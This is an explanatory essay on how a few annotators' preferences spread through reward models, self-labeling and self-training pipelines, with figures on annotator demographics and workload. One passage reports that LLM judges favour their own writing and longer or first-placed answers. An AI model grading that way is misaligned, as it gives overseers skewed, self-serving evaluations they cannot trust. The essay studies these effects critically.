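# How the values of a few seed annotators spread through self-training

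## What a seed of human judgments is and how values enter it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, first learn from very large amounts of general text, a stage called pretraining. In post-training, developers shape how the model answers people. Where an answer can't be checked as right or wrong, developers have relied on people called annotators, whom they pay or recruit to write, rank or rate answers, and then trained the model on the results. Human judgments are expensive, so some developers collect only a small set of them, or write a short list of rules, and have models produce the remaining labels. This small human starting set is called the seed. If the people who produced it share an opinion, or just a habit of judging, a model that millions of people use may learn it from the labels.

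### From one annotator's choice to a model that labels

MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 comparisons, contains the prompt "What are some acceptable ways to physically discipline your pet?" and two answers to it. One answer rejects physical discipline as a way to train or correct an animal, and the other starts to list acceptable ways. Four annotators compared each pair in the dataset, and they disagreed on this one. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses it to illustrate disagreements over refusals.

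If an annotator picks the answer that rejects physical discipline, the dataset gains a preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label marking the one the annotator judged better. The annotator's reason usually isn't recorded.

The developer can then train a reward model on this pair and thousands like it. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that stands in for the grade a person would have given. A single label has little effect on these scores, but a preference that runs through many labels can shift them. If most of the annotators dislike physical punishment, for example, training may raise the scores of answers that condemn it, even for prompts no annotator saw, such as one about smacking a toddler. The trained reward model can then label new pairs in place of the annotators. It scores two answers to a new prompt, and the higher-scoring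 one gets a "better" label that looks the same in the training file as a human label.

Instead of a reward model, the developer can use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade or compare responses. In self-labeling, the labels come from the model being trained or from another model descended from the same seed. Self-training is the broader term for training a model on its own outputs or labels, often over several rounds. In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs and can acquire the teacher's values as well.

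Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Spread Preference Annotation*, use the model itself, rather than a separate judge, to label new pairs. They train it on a seed of 2,000 labeled pairs, then have it write two answers to each new prompt. For each answer, they compute how much more probable it is under the current model than under the model before seed training. They label the answer with the larger increase "preferred", so whatever the seed made more likely counts as better when the model trains on these new pairs.

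### How votes become scores

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \dfrac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$

Only the gap between the scores matters, since adding the same amount to both doesn't change the result. If 60 of 100 annotators prefer A, the formula reproduces their split when the gap equals the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, about 0.41. An even split gives a gap of zero, and a 90/10 split gives about 2.2.

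Under the standard interpretation, P is the probability that an annotator picked at random from a population prefers A. Both *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) and *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) explain it this way. Each label is then one random draw, but the formula does not specify the population. If ten people labeled the seed, the labels are draws from those ten, and the formula does not correct for whom the developer hired.

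A gap of 0.41 preserves the minority view, because anyone can calculate the 40% from the scores. But developers commonly reduce several annotators' labels to a majority vote, which records only that A won. A bigger gap always fits that result slightly better, so training keeps widening the gap until other examples or the limits of training stop it. Keeping every individual label helps less than one might hope. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on majority votes and on individual labels, and found that the models separated the answers in disputed pairs about as decisively as in agreed ones. For pairs that most annotators called a tie, one leading reward model gave the answer it scored higher a 0.76 chance of winning on average, when it should have been near 0.5.

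Self-labeling can also lose information about disagreement among annotators. Kim and colleagues assign the label to whichever answer has a probability above 0.5. A gap of 0.41 gives A a probability of 0.6, so A always gets the label. Over 100 similar pairs, randomly drawn annotators would have produced about 60 labels one way and 40 the other, but the model produces all 100 the same way. Kim and colleagues soften the labels the model is least confident about because they regard low confidence as a sign of labeling noise, but their method cannot distinguish noise from real disagreement.

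### Two ways of training on the seed

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer shows the model a prompt and a good response, and training raises the probability of that response. SFT uses no rejected answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses preference pairs and skips the reward model. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen earlier copy of the model. DPO still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with an answer's score defined as how far its probability has risen above the frozen copy's, times a constant.

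For *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion at many points during post-training, and classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. The models' stances were mostly set during SFT, often very early, and barely changed during preference training on two popular datasets. The researchers explain that the chosen and rejected answers in those datasets mostly differ in wordiness, tone or writing style, and hardly ever in stance. When they built pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it, DPO did shift the models' stances, most strongly toward those the models already leaned to. A seed of preference pairs may therefore carry few opinions because its annotators never had opposing stances to choose between, a limit that doesn't apply to a seed of written example answers.

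### What a label can carry

The pet annotator could have chosen the answer for at least four reasons, all of which produce the same label. The annotator may have found it more accurate or more useful, which is a judgment of quality, or preferred it because it was shorter and calmer, which is a matter of taste in style. The annotator may believe that hitting animals is wrong, which is an opinion on a contested matter. Or the annotator may have been tired and misread the question.

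Much of the disagreement between annotators is about style. Excluding pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that annotators disagreed over which answer was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, a similar dataset from the chip company NVIDIA. They then sorted samples of these disputes by hand, allowing several causes for each. Differences in length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Disagreement over whether to refuse on safety grounds played a part in 16% of the MultiPref cases and none of the HelpSteer2 cases. So the share of moral disagreement depends heavily on what people asked the chatbots.

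*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) looked for the features that predict which answer wins, holding length constant. On LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's win rate by 19 percentage points. In PRISM, a dataset that steered annotators toward contested topics such as abortion and religion, answers that declined to express a personal opinion lost 14 points, and answers that asserted a definite opinion lost 8. A developer who mixes LMArena votes with HH-RLHF, an early dataset from Anthropic, is averaging over a disagreement. LMArena visitors voted heavily against refusals, while HH-RLHF annotators marked down answers that went along with violent or illegal requests.

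Judgments about quality are easy to misread as judgments about values. In Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta, answers that emphasized sustainability lost 34 points. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability had mostly been irrelevant to the question, so the annotators were judging quality. Hostility to environmentalism is also an unlikely explanation because three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political center or on the left. A reward model trained on their labels could still learn to mark sustainability down even where it is relevant, and its scores would then reflect a "value" that few of the annotators shared.

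*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) takes the usual view that developers should fix disagreement that comes from inattention or unclear guidelines, which is noise, and keep disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experience, which is signal. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, add that people also give ratings when they have no opinion to report. One annotator scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a routine greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Of 44 cases in which someone gave an identical exchange clearly different scores, the researchers classed 25 as the absence of any real preference and 14 as preferences that people made up on the spot. The sample is small and includes only inconsistent ratings, so it does not show how often people give ratings without having an opinion.

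They also found that careless annotators' errors can lean in one direction instead of cancelling out. In a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the annotators rated content about 13 points less harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half did. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A model could learn this bias as if it were leniency.

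### Where else a model's values come from

Even when a seed has a strong and consistent slant, other influences also shape the model's values, most obviously pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared reward models built on Gemma, Google's family of open models, with others built on Llama, Meta's. Two of them came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based one gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom". The same contrast appeared in the underlying models before any preference training, and it persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data. Movva and colleagues doubt how far findings from one-word answers extend to ordinary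 requests, which seems fair. Still, models trained on identical labels can end up with different values, so a slant in a finished model does not necessarily come from the annotators.

The developer also gives annotators instructions, often pages of them, on what to reward. Lambert notes in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on post-training, that labs normally don't publish these instructions. OpenAI published the ones for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022 and later took them down. Without the instructions, an outsider can't tell whether a pattern in the labels reflects the annotators' own views or a guideline they were following.

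The candidate answers also limit which values enter the seed, because annotators can only choose among the answers they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, others a secular one. If the model that generates the candidates only offers secular comfort, a religious annotator picks the best secular answer, and the dataset doesn't record that they would have preferred a religious one. Across 21 models, sets of four ordinary samples contained an answer with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking for four answers that represent diverse values raised that to 60%. The choice of prompts also limits which values are recorded, since a dataset full of coding questions captures little about annotators'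 views on grief.

When a model does the labeling, its own biases also enter the labels. LLM judges can favor whichever answer comes first or runs longer, and many favor their own writing. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two other models had scored as nearly equal, so that a judge's preference for its own answer was unlikely to reflect better quality. More capable models were often no fairer, and some were worse. Biases also differ between judges. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most models leaned toward longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 leaned toward shorter ones. A pipeline with a narrow seed and an LLM judge therefore produces labels that mix the annotators' leanings with the judge's without distinguishing them.

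### The chain that has to hold

A few annotators' values can spread through self-training only if people label differently, models learn the difference, and self-labeling enlarges it.

The differences between people have to come from something lasting, such as their beliefs or background. A slip that the same person would not repeat only adds noise. A model has to learn the difference from the labels, despite the influence of pretraining and even though most pairs differ only in style. For self-labeling to enlarge the difference, the model's labels have to be more lopsided than the human labels it began with. The 0.5 threshold shows one way this could happen in a single step, but not whether the effect builds up over repeated rounds.

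Researchers have mostly tested these links separately, on different models and different data, so good evidence for one link is not evidence for the next. It is particularly easy to confuse learning an imbalance in the training data with amplifying it, which means giving answers that are more imbalanced than the data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on survey answers from two opposing groups, mixed in known proportions. On questions that the training data covered, models that answered without reasoning first sided with the larger group more often than the data did. This is amplification, but every label came from the survey rather than from a model. Ordinary training can exaggerate a majority by itself, so an experiment on self-labeling has to show more amplification than ordinary training produces.

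## How training pipelines turn a few human labels into many

To generate many labels from a few human ones, a developer needs new prompts, candidate answers, and a way to pick the better answer without asking a person. Language models can supply all three. Published pipelines differ most in how they pick the better answer, and that step largely determines how much of the annotators' judgment reaches the final model.

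### A model that grades its own answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama 2 70B to grade its own answers. They started with two small sets of examples from Open Assistant, a public dataset of conversations that people wrote and ranked. They used 3,200 prompts with their top-ranked answers to train the model to respond to requests, and 1,630 examples of judging to train it to grade.

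The judgments in the judging examples came only partly from people. Open Assistant provides human rankings of answers but no scores or reasons, so the researchers had a model trained on the first set write a short justification and a score out of five for each answer. They kept its output only when the scores put the answers in the same order as the human ranking.

The scores follow a rubric that the researchers adapted from an earlier prompt. An answer earns one point for being relevant, another for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for answering its basic elements usefully. The fourth point requires a well-organized answer "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective", and the fifth requires expert knowledge without padding. The rubric's wording affected the model's agreement with human rankings more than the judging examples did. Before the model had seen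 any of these examples, it agreed with the human rankings on 65.1% of pairs with this rubric, but on only 26.6% with an older one that described five levels of quality. Training on the 1,630 examples then raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%.

Each round of self-training then went as follows:

1. Llama 2-Chat, a separate model, wrote new prompts in imitation of eight examples, six of them from the seed.
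2. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model graded each answer three times, and the researchers averaged the grades.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair, unless their scores were equal, in which case the researchers discarded the pair.
5. The model trained on the new pairs with DPO.

The first round produced 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942, for a total of 10,906. That is about 2.3 pairs for each of the 4,830 seed examples, or about 6.7 for each judging example among them.

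Human judgments from outside the small seed set also entered this pipeline. Meta had trained Llama 2-Chat, which wrote the prompts, with more than a million human annotations. The researchers used Claude 2, an Anthropic model, to compare successive versions of the model being trained and decide when to stop.

After two rounds, the model agreed with held-out human rankings on 81.7% of pairs. Those rankings also come from Open Assistant, so the model had moved closer to the people who supplied its seed data. A different group might have ranked the same answers differently. The rubric does not mention moral or political views, and the researchers did not measure them.

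### Labels from a change in probability

Kim and colleagues dispense with the rubric. Their method, Spread Preference Annotation (SPA), relies instead on how far training has raised each answer's probability. If π₀ is the model before seed training and π is the current model, the probability that answer A beats answer B is

$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \dfrac{\pi(A)}{\pi_0(A)} - \beta \log \dfrac{\pi(B)}{\pi_0(B)}\right)$

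Here σ converts the gap between two Bradley-Terry scores into a probability, and β is a constant the researchers set to 0.1. Suppose training has made A 20 times as probable as before and B twice as probable. The gap between their scores is 0.1 times the natural logarithm of 10, or 0.23. This gives a probability of about 56% that A is preferred over B, which is enough for A to get the "preferred" label.

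After training on its 2,000 seed pairs, the model labels its own answers to 8,000 new prompts, trains on those labels, and repeats this with 20,000 and then 30,000 more prompts. At one pair per prompt, this produces 58,000 self-labeled pairs, or 29 for each seed pair. Because the baseline π₀ stays fixed while the model changes every round, the third round's labels reflect everything the model has learned since the start, including from its own labels in the first two rounds.

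SPA softens the labels of the 10% of pairs in which the model has the least confidence, training on each as if its label had a 90% chance of being right. It estimates confidence by exaggerating the difference between the model in training and the model at the start of the round. This approximates a model with more preference training and takes little compute. Removing these corrections lowers the main score by only about one percentage point.

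That score comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model, compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a GPT-4 model. The score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins, adjusted for the judge's bias toward long answers. A 7-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral scored 9.0% after training on the seed alone. After three rounds of self-labeling it scored 15.4%, higher than the 11.8% scored by a similar model trained on all of the roughly 60,000 labels in the original dataset.

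The size of the seed still mattered. After two rounds, the score was 10.4% with about 500 seed labels, 16.2% with 2,000 and 18.5% with about 6,000. Kim and colleagues also repeated the experiment with three randomly chosen seeds of 2,000 labels. The three models scored 9.0%, 8.7% and 9.5% when trained on the seeds alone, and 16.2%, 13.8% and 16.4% after two rounds of self-labeling. The gap between the best and worst seed grew from 0.8 points to 2.6, but the scores without the length adjustment stayed within about a third of a point of one another. The wider gap is therefore weak evidence that self-labeling magnifies small differences between seeds, especially since there were only three seeds, all from the same dataset. The experiment also does not show what would have happened if people with different opinions had labeled each seed.

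SPA also worked without new seed labels. It labeled pairs using the difference between a Mistral model that already followed instructions and the raw pretrained version, which served as the baseline. The score rose from 10.1% to 11.6%. Mistral's own instruction training created the difference between the two versions, so SPA was spreading the preferences of whoever wrote or labeled the data for that training.

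### A "human" seed that GPT-4 labeled

The 2,000 seed labels that Kim and colleagues describe as human are GPT-4's judgments. They come from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with about 64,000 prompts and four model-written answers to each. GPT-4 scored those answers for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026).

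Because GPT-4 both labeled the seed and judged the final test, the experiment shows that a model can learn to write answers GPT-4 rates highly from 2,000 of GPT-4's judgments. That is still good evidence that a small seed can spread through self-labeling, but not evidence about the values of a small group of human annotators. The people whose feedback OpenAI used to train GPT-4 influenced these labels only indirectly, and their preferences are mixed with whatever else GPT-4 learned. Any study that uses UltraFeedback as a stand-in for human preferences has the same problem.

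### Gold labels, silver labels and 26 million pairs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger pipeline, which the company Skywork AI used to train a set of reward models rather than a chatbot. The team collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public datasets instead of generating new answers, then tried to determine which of the existing labels they could trust.

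The first stage used human annotators and ran for eight rounds. Before an annotator saw a pair, language models described the type of task, how objective and how controversial it was, and what a good answer should contain, and wrote a guideline for judging that pair. The annotator checked and corrected this description, then followed it to choose the better answer. Annotators could use search engines and chatbots but could not leave the decision to them. The team calls the resulting labels "gold".

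Several language models then labeled more pairs, with up to eight similar gold examples in their instructions, and their combined answers became the "silver" labels. The team trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones. For each gold pair the reward model got wrong, the pipeline fetched up to eight similar pairs to label in the next round. It fetched fewer for pairs the reward model got right with confidence. The annotators' judgments therefore served as examples for the language models to imitate and also determined which pairs those models labeled next.

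The gold examples changed the machine labels considerably. Language models that relabeled the gold pairs without human guidance matched the annotators on 63% of subjective pairs. With human guidance and similar gold examples, the models matched them on 84%. People who labeled the same kind of pair without AI tools matched them on only 76%. Liu and colleagues present this as a gain in quality, which it may well be for factual questions. For subjective ones, it also means the machine labels reproduced one small team's verdicts more faithfully than people working without AI tools did.

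No people took part in the second stage, which covered the tens of millions of remaining pairs. The team had put every pair with an original human label into the first stage, so the second stage started with only machine labels. One filter kept a label if the best reward model from the first stage agreed with it. If it disagreed, the language models decided, again with gold examples to imitate. Another filter used a reward model trained only on gold labels as a substitute for the annotators. It kept a label if this model agreed and either the language models or the best reward model did too. The final collection contains 26 million pairs. For one experimental model, the team reversed labels from the 14 million rejected pairs and added them to the training data, which improved its scores.

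People checked very few of these labels. According to one of the paper's appendices, fewer than 20 trained annotators, helped by some of the authors, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. Another appendix reports that people fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, or "a couple percent" of the final collection. The paper doesn't reconcile the two figures, but the second is only an upper limit. If the weekly figures are right, people checked less than half of one percent of the collection.

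The small share of human labels had a large effect. Over the eight rounds of the first stage, the reward model trained with human guidance reached an average benchmark score of 83, while one trained with language models and no human guidance leveled off at 74 to 75. The benchmarks mostly test accuracy, safety and general quality, so the comparison shows that the annotators' labels were useful, but not what opinions those labels reflected.

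### How far each seed label stretches

| Pipeline | Seed | Pairs with machine-made or machine-checked labels | Pairs per seed item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 4,830 examples based on human answers and rankings | 10,906 | 2.3 |
| Kim and colleagues | 2,000 pairs labeled by GPT-4 | 58,000 | 29 |
| Liu and colleagues | Fewer than 500,000 human-checked pairs, probably 80,000 to 120,000 | About 26 million | More than 50, probably 220 to 330 |

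The ratios are not strictly comparable because a model both wrote and labeled the answers in the first two pipelines, whereas Skywork's pipeline mostly accepted or rejected existing labels. Skywork had fewer than 20 trained annotators, so its collection contains more than 1.3 million pairs per annotator.

A high ratio of machine labels to human labels does not by itself make a slant worse. If 60% of the seed labels favor one kind of answer and the machine labels keep that proportion, 26 million labels are no more slanted than 100,000. But a high ratio limits how well developers can correct an unrepresentative seed by collecting more data. Machine labels based on the same few annotators' labels make the estimate of those annotators' preferences more precise but add no information about anyone else's.

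Skywork disclosed that people checked only a "couple percent" of a recent preference collection. That figure applies to a set of openly released reward models, and the companies behind the most popular chatbots may check a different share. Still, the influence of such models extends beyond their developer. Liu and colleagues used their reward models to train chat models built on Llama and Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and other researchers use these reward models to measure whether training has worked.

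### What confidence filters may remove

All three pipelines learn less from pairs the labeler is unsure about. Yuan and colleagues discard ties, and Kim and colleagues soften the least confident labels. The Skywork annotators started with objective and uncontroversial pairs, and the team discarded pairs an annotator could not decide on. This saves effort and removes many bad labels. But a labeler's uncertainty may also mean that reasonable people disagree, and then the same rule removes the pairs that show a difference in values.

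Afzali and colleagues tested how well a model's confidence works as a guide to which of its labels to train on. They trained a very small model on 30% of a human-labeled preference dataset, had it label the other 70%, and trained a larger model on the new labels. With Qwen models, training on only the 30% of these labels in which the small model was most confident gave an average score of 66.9%, compared with 60.8% for all of the small model's labels and 60.4% for the original human labels.

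Their main method keeps every pair but gives it a weight. If the small model puts the probability that A is better at P, where A is the answer it prefers, the weight is

$C = 2(P - 0.5)$

An even split gets a weight of zero. If the small model's probabilities matched the real division among annotators, a pair that split them 60/40 would get a weight of 0.2, and a pair that split them 90/10 would get 0.8. The first pair would then have a quarter of the second's influence on training. A filter that kept only the most confident labels would probably drop the 60/40 pair.

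This depends on whether the small model is actually less confident about contested pairs, which Afzali and colleagues did not measure. They printed a few low-confidence pairs. In one, the two answers are identical. In another, a user asks how to steal money from a bank account, and both answers offer help. In a third, the answers recommend different Pixar films. None of these is an obvious clash of values. If the small model is as decisive about contested pairs as the reward models that Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested, the filter would keep many of them, and training would give the winning side's label close to full weight.

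People in the minority lose out in both cases. If the filter drops a disputed pair, the model's answer to that kind of question depends on its pretraining and on other examples. If the filter keeps the pair, the model learns the majority's answer as though no one had objected. Researchers could find out which is more common by running a confidence filter on a dataset that preserves each annotator's label, such as MultiPref, and counting how many disputed pairs it keeps.

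Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol "may not fully capture minority preferences", because annotators followed a guideline for each pair instead of giving their own view. They also had a practical reason to avoid disagreement. In early experiments, reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to pick up irrelevant features such as text formatting. They estimate that 6.2% of the pairs in their collection are highly controversial and 73.8% are hardly controversial. Controversy is low in large part because questions about facts and code make up over 70% of the collection.

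The finding that confident machine labels beat human ones also needs some care. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF and a dataset of Reddit summaries, the small models agreed with the human labels on only about 61% to 69% of pairs, so the larger models often learned from labels that contradicted the human ones. The score measures how often a reward model prefers the trained model's answer to the answer it gave before preference training. For two of the three main datasets, that reward model is from Skywork-Reward-V2, so "better than human labels" partly means closer to the preferences of a model that fewer than 20 annotators helped to shape. When GPT-4 was the judge instead, confidence weighting still came out ahead on average, so the result is unlikely to be just a quirk of Skywork's model, though it still relies on a machine judge.

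### When the seed is skewed

Afzali and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears more directly on values. One part of HH-RLHF has labels that favor the more helpful answer, and another has labels that favor the less harmful one. The researchers trained the small labeler on different mixtures of the two, then had it label the same balanced set of pairs each time, so that only the seed data changed between runs.

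| Seed for the small labeler | Larger model's score on harmlessness | Larger model's score on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 80% harmlessness, 20% helpfulness | 61.6% | 60.5% |
| Half and half | 60.5% | 63.6% |
| 20% harmlessness, 80% helpfulness | 56.1% | 67.1% |

The larger model, with 14 times as many parameters as the labeler, shifted in the direction of the seed even though the seed influenced it only through machine-made labels. The researchers also deliberately reversed some of the harmlessness labels. As the share of reversed labels rose from 5% to 20%, the larger model's harmlessness score fell from 69.3% to 65.1%.

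Each result comes from a single training run, and scores in the study's other comparisons often varied by two to four points between parts of the test set. The 1.1-point gain in the first row could therefore easily be chance. The overall pattern is more convincing because both scores move in the expected direction at each step. The experiment supports the second link in the chain, that models learn a difference in the labels, and shows that the difference can persist when a machine labeler passes it on. It does not test amplification, since no one compared the slant in the larger model with that in the seed. The seeds also differed in what annotators were asked to judge, not in who they were.

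Seed labels carry over less well when the labeler stays fixed while the answers it labels change. Afzali and colleagues had the small model label answers that the larger one produced as it trained, and the score on HH-RLHF was 55.1%, compared with 85.3% when a ready-made reward model did the labeling. They attribute the lower score to the new answers looking too different from those in the seed. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by updating the labeler every round, but each round's labels then depend on the previous round's, so preferences can drift.

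### Written principles as a seed

A developer can also start from rules instead of labels. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers published in 2022, a language model uses a short list of written principles to criticize, revise and compare answers. Its comparisons are used to train a reward model, which guides the chatbot's training. Kim and colleagues adapted the comparison step for one of their baselines, in which they told the labeler to "choose the response that is the most helpful, honest, and harmless."

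A seed of written principles has no expansion ratio, because one sentence can be used to label any number of pairs. The principles carry the values of the people who wrote them, who may be even fewer than the annotators in a small labeled seed. But outsiders can read a published principle and object to it, whereas 2,000 preference labels come without reasons. The two kinds of seed also overlap. The rubric in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* is effectively a set of written principles, and the Skywork annotators followed guidelines that language models had drafted.

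Written principles leave more for the labeling model to fill in than labeled examples do. An instruction to prefer the more harmless answer does not settle whether an answer that permits smacking a toddler is harmful, or whether refusing to discuss the subject is worse. Labeled seed examples could show how particular people decided such cases. Given only the principle, the labeling model relies on what it learned in pretraining and from earlier annotators, so two developers who use the same principles with different models may get different labels.

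## Who the annotators were, as far as the documents say

Machine labeling can turn the judgments of a few people into millions of labels, but developers have published little about who those people were. The fullest accounts come from projects between 2020 and 2023. The models from those projects are outdated, but the accounts are still useful because later documents contain less detail and because other developers trained on some of the same labels. The accounts describe the seed annotators but don't test whether other people would have labeled differently, so on their own they are not evidence for any step in the spread of annotators' values.

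### Surveys with few answers

In 2020, OpenAI trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using annotators' comparisons of summaries. It found the annotators through the freelance marketplace Upwork and two labeling companies, and 21 of them answered an optional, anonymous survey. Of these, 62% were women, 43% were White, 45% were American and 30% were Filipino. Each person accounts for about five percentage points, and the annotators who didn't answer may have differed from those who did.

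*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT's annotators as a team of about 40 contractors from Upwork and the labeling company Scale AI. Nineteen of them answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Ethnicity, nationality and place of residence are easy to confuse, and the survey asked about the first two separately but not about the third.

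Ten of the 19 identified as Southeast Asian, six as White, three as Latinx, two as Black and one as East Asian, with some people choosing more than one. The nationality percentages fit 18 answers: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans, and one person from each of seven other countries. Only the four Filipinos gave a Southeast Asian nationality, but ten people identified as Southeast Asian. The survey had no "South Asian" option, so Bangladeshi or Indian annotators probably picked the closest one.

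Ouyang and colleagues write that their annotators mostly come from the United States or Southeast Asia, but only seven of the 18 answers to their survey's nationality question were American or Filipino. OpenAI may have known from its hiring records where the contractors lived, but we can't confirm this from the survey. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a review of developers' documents, reports that 53% of the annotators were based in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States. But 53% is the share of respondents who gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian, and 17% is the share who gave their nationality as American.

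The missing answers are a bigger problem than the wording. If the team had exactly 40 members, 22 of them gave no nationality, so Americans could have made up anywhere from 3 of the 40 (8%) to 25 (63%). The survey also found that 14 of the 19 respondents were under 35 and that 17 had a university degree. Those majorities are larger, but they also leave out the team members who didn't answer.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used a crowdsourcing platform to recruit annotators for Sparrow, a chatbot that looks up evidence on the web (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*). It admitted only native English speakers who lived in the United Kingdom and had at least an undergraduate degree. Of these annotators, 81% were White, 54% were women and 34% had a postgraduate degree. The demographic tables don't give the number of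 people behind the percentages, so a reader can't work out how precise they are.

Open Assistant, which supplied the seed for the self-grading model of Yuan and colleagues, let anyone contribute, and more than 13,500 volunteers did. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a survey announced on the project's channel on Discord, a chat platform. It received 270 answers, equal to about 2% of the volunteers. Of those who answered, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. The paper notes that this method favors people who use Discord and were active when the announcement appeared. Elsewhere, however, it gives 89.1% as the share of men among "the annotators" rather than among those who answered.

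Anyone could volunteer, but the volunteers came largely from the audiences that the organizers and their supporters already had, so they were not a cross-section of the public. The project started among English-speaking developers of open-source machine learning, and English is the most common language in the data. Spanish comes second because prominent figures in Spanish-speaking machine learning publicized the project.

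| Project | Answers to demographic questions | Who could have answered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summarization (2020) | 21 | Annotators who chose to take part |
| WebGPT (2021) | None published | The published survey covered job satisfaction only |
| InstructGPT (2022) | 19 of about 40 | Annotators who chose to take part |
| Sparrow (2022) | Number not given | UK residents with English as a first language and a degree |
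| Open Assistant (2023) | 270 of more than 13,500 | Volunteers who saw an announcement on Discord |

### Five people who produced half the data

Some annotators do far more of the work than others, so even a complete survey of annotators would not show whose judgments a model learned from. The clearest figures are for WebGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that searched the web to answer questions. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) reports that 10 contractors from Upwork provided about a quarter of the data and 46 from the labeling company Surge AI provided the rest. Five of the 56 provided about half of all the data. The paper thanks 35 contractors by name, but the only background it gives for the contractors is that they were generally highly educated, usually with at least an undergraduate degree.

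A standard way to measure this kind of concentration is to ask how many equal contributors would produce it. If person i provided a share sᵢ of the data, that number is

$N = \dfrac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$

The sum of squared shares is the chance that two randomly chosen pieces of data come from the same person. Nakano and colleagues give only the combined share of the top five, so the calculation needs an assumption. Suppose that each of the five provided 10% and that the other 51 split the remaining half equally:

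$5 \times 0.10^2 + 51 \times \left(\dfrac{0.50}{51}\right)^2 \approx 0.050 + 0.005 = 0.055$

One divided by 0.055 is about 18, so the 56 contractors are equivalent to about 18 annotators contributing equally. That is the highest number the published totals allow, because it assumes equal shares within each group. If one of the five had provided 30% and the other four 5% each, the number would fall to between nine and ten.

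The formula measures how work was divided but not how much people's views differed, so 18 annotators who share a view still count as 18. If all 56 had judged alike, the concentration of work among a few of them would have made no difference. But if the five largest contributors had shared an unusual preference, the model would have learned it from half the data.

These contractors' comparisons also reached models outside OpenAI. Nakano and colleagues released a dataset of them. According to Chalkidis, Meta used it, along with OpenAI's summarization data and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, to train the reward models for Llama 2. Meta added more than a million comparisons of its own, which must have diluted the effect of any one contractor.

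Open Assistant had a similar imbalance. Kilcher and colleagues report that a small number of "power users" contributed a significant share of the dataset, and warn that the dataset probably over-represents those users' values and interests. The imbalance is harder to see in InstructGPT because Ouyang and colleagues do not say how the work was divided. They do say that, to save money, they had most comparisons labeled by only one contractor each, so nobody can tell whether a second contractor would have ranked those answers differently. The reward model's training set had about 33,000 prompts, or roughly 800 for each of 40 contractors if they shared the work equally.

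### Choosing annotators who agree with the researchers

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues screened candidate annotators in four ways. They measured how often candidates agreed with them on how to rank answers and on which texts were "sensitive", meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings, for example because they were violent, judgmental or political. They graded answers that candidates wrote to delicate prompts. They also asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge, because the researchers wanted a team with wide coverage and could not legally hire by demographic group. They made the final choice subjectively, with soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on the first two tests and a score of 6 out of 7 on the third.

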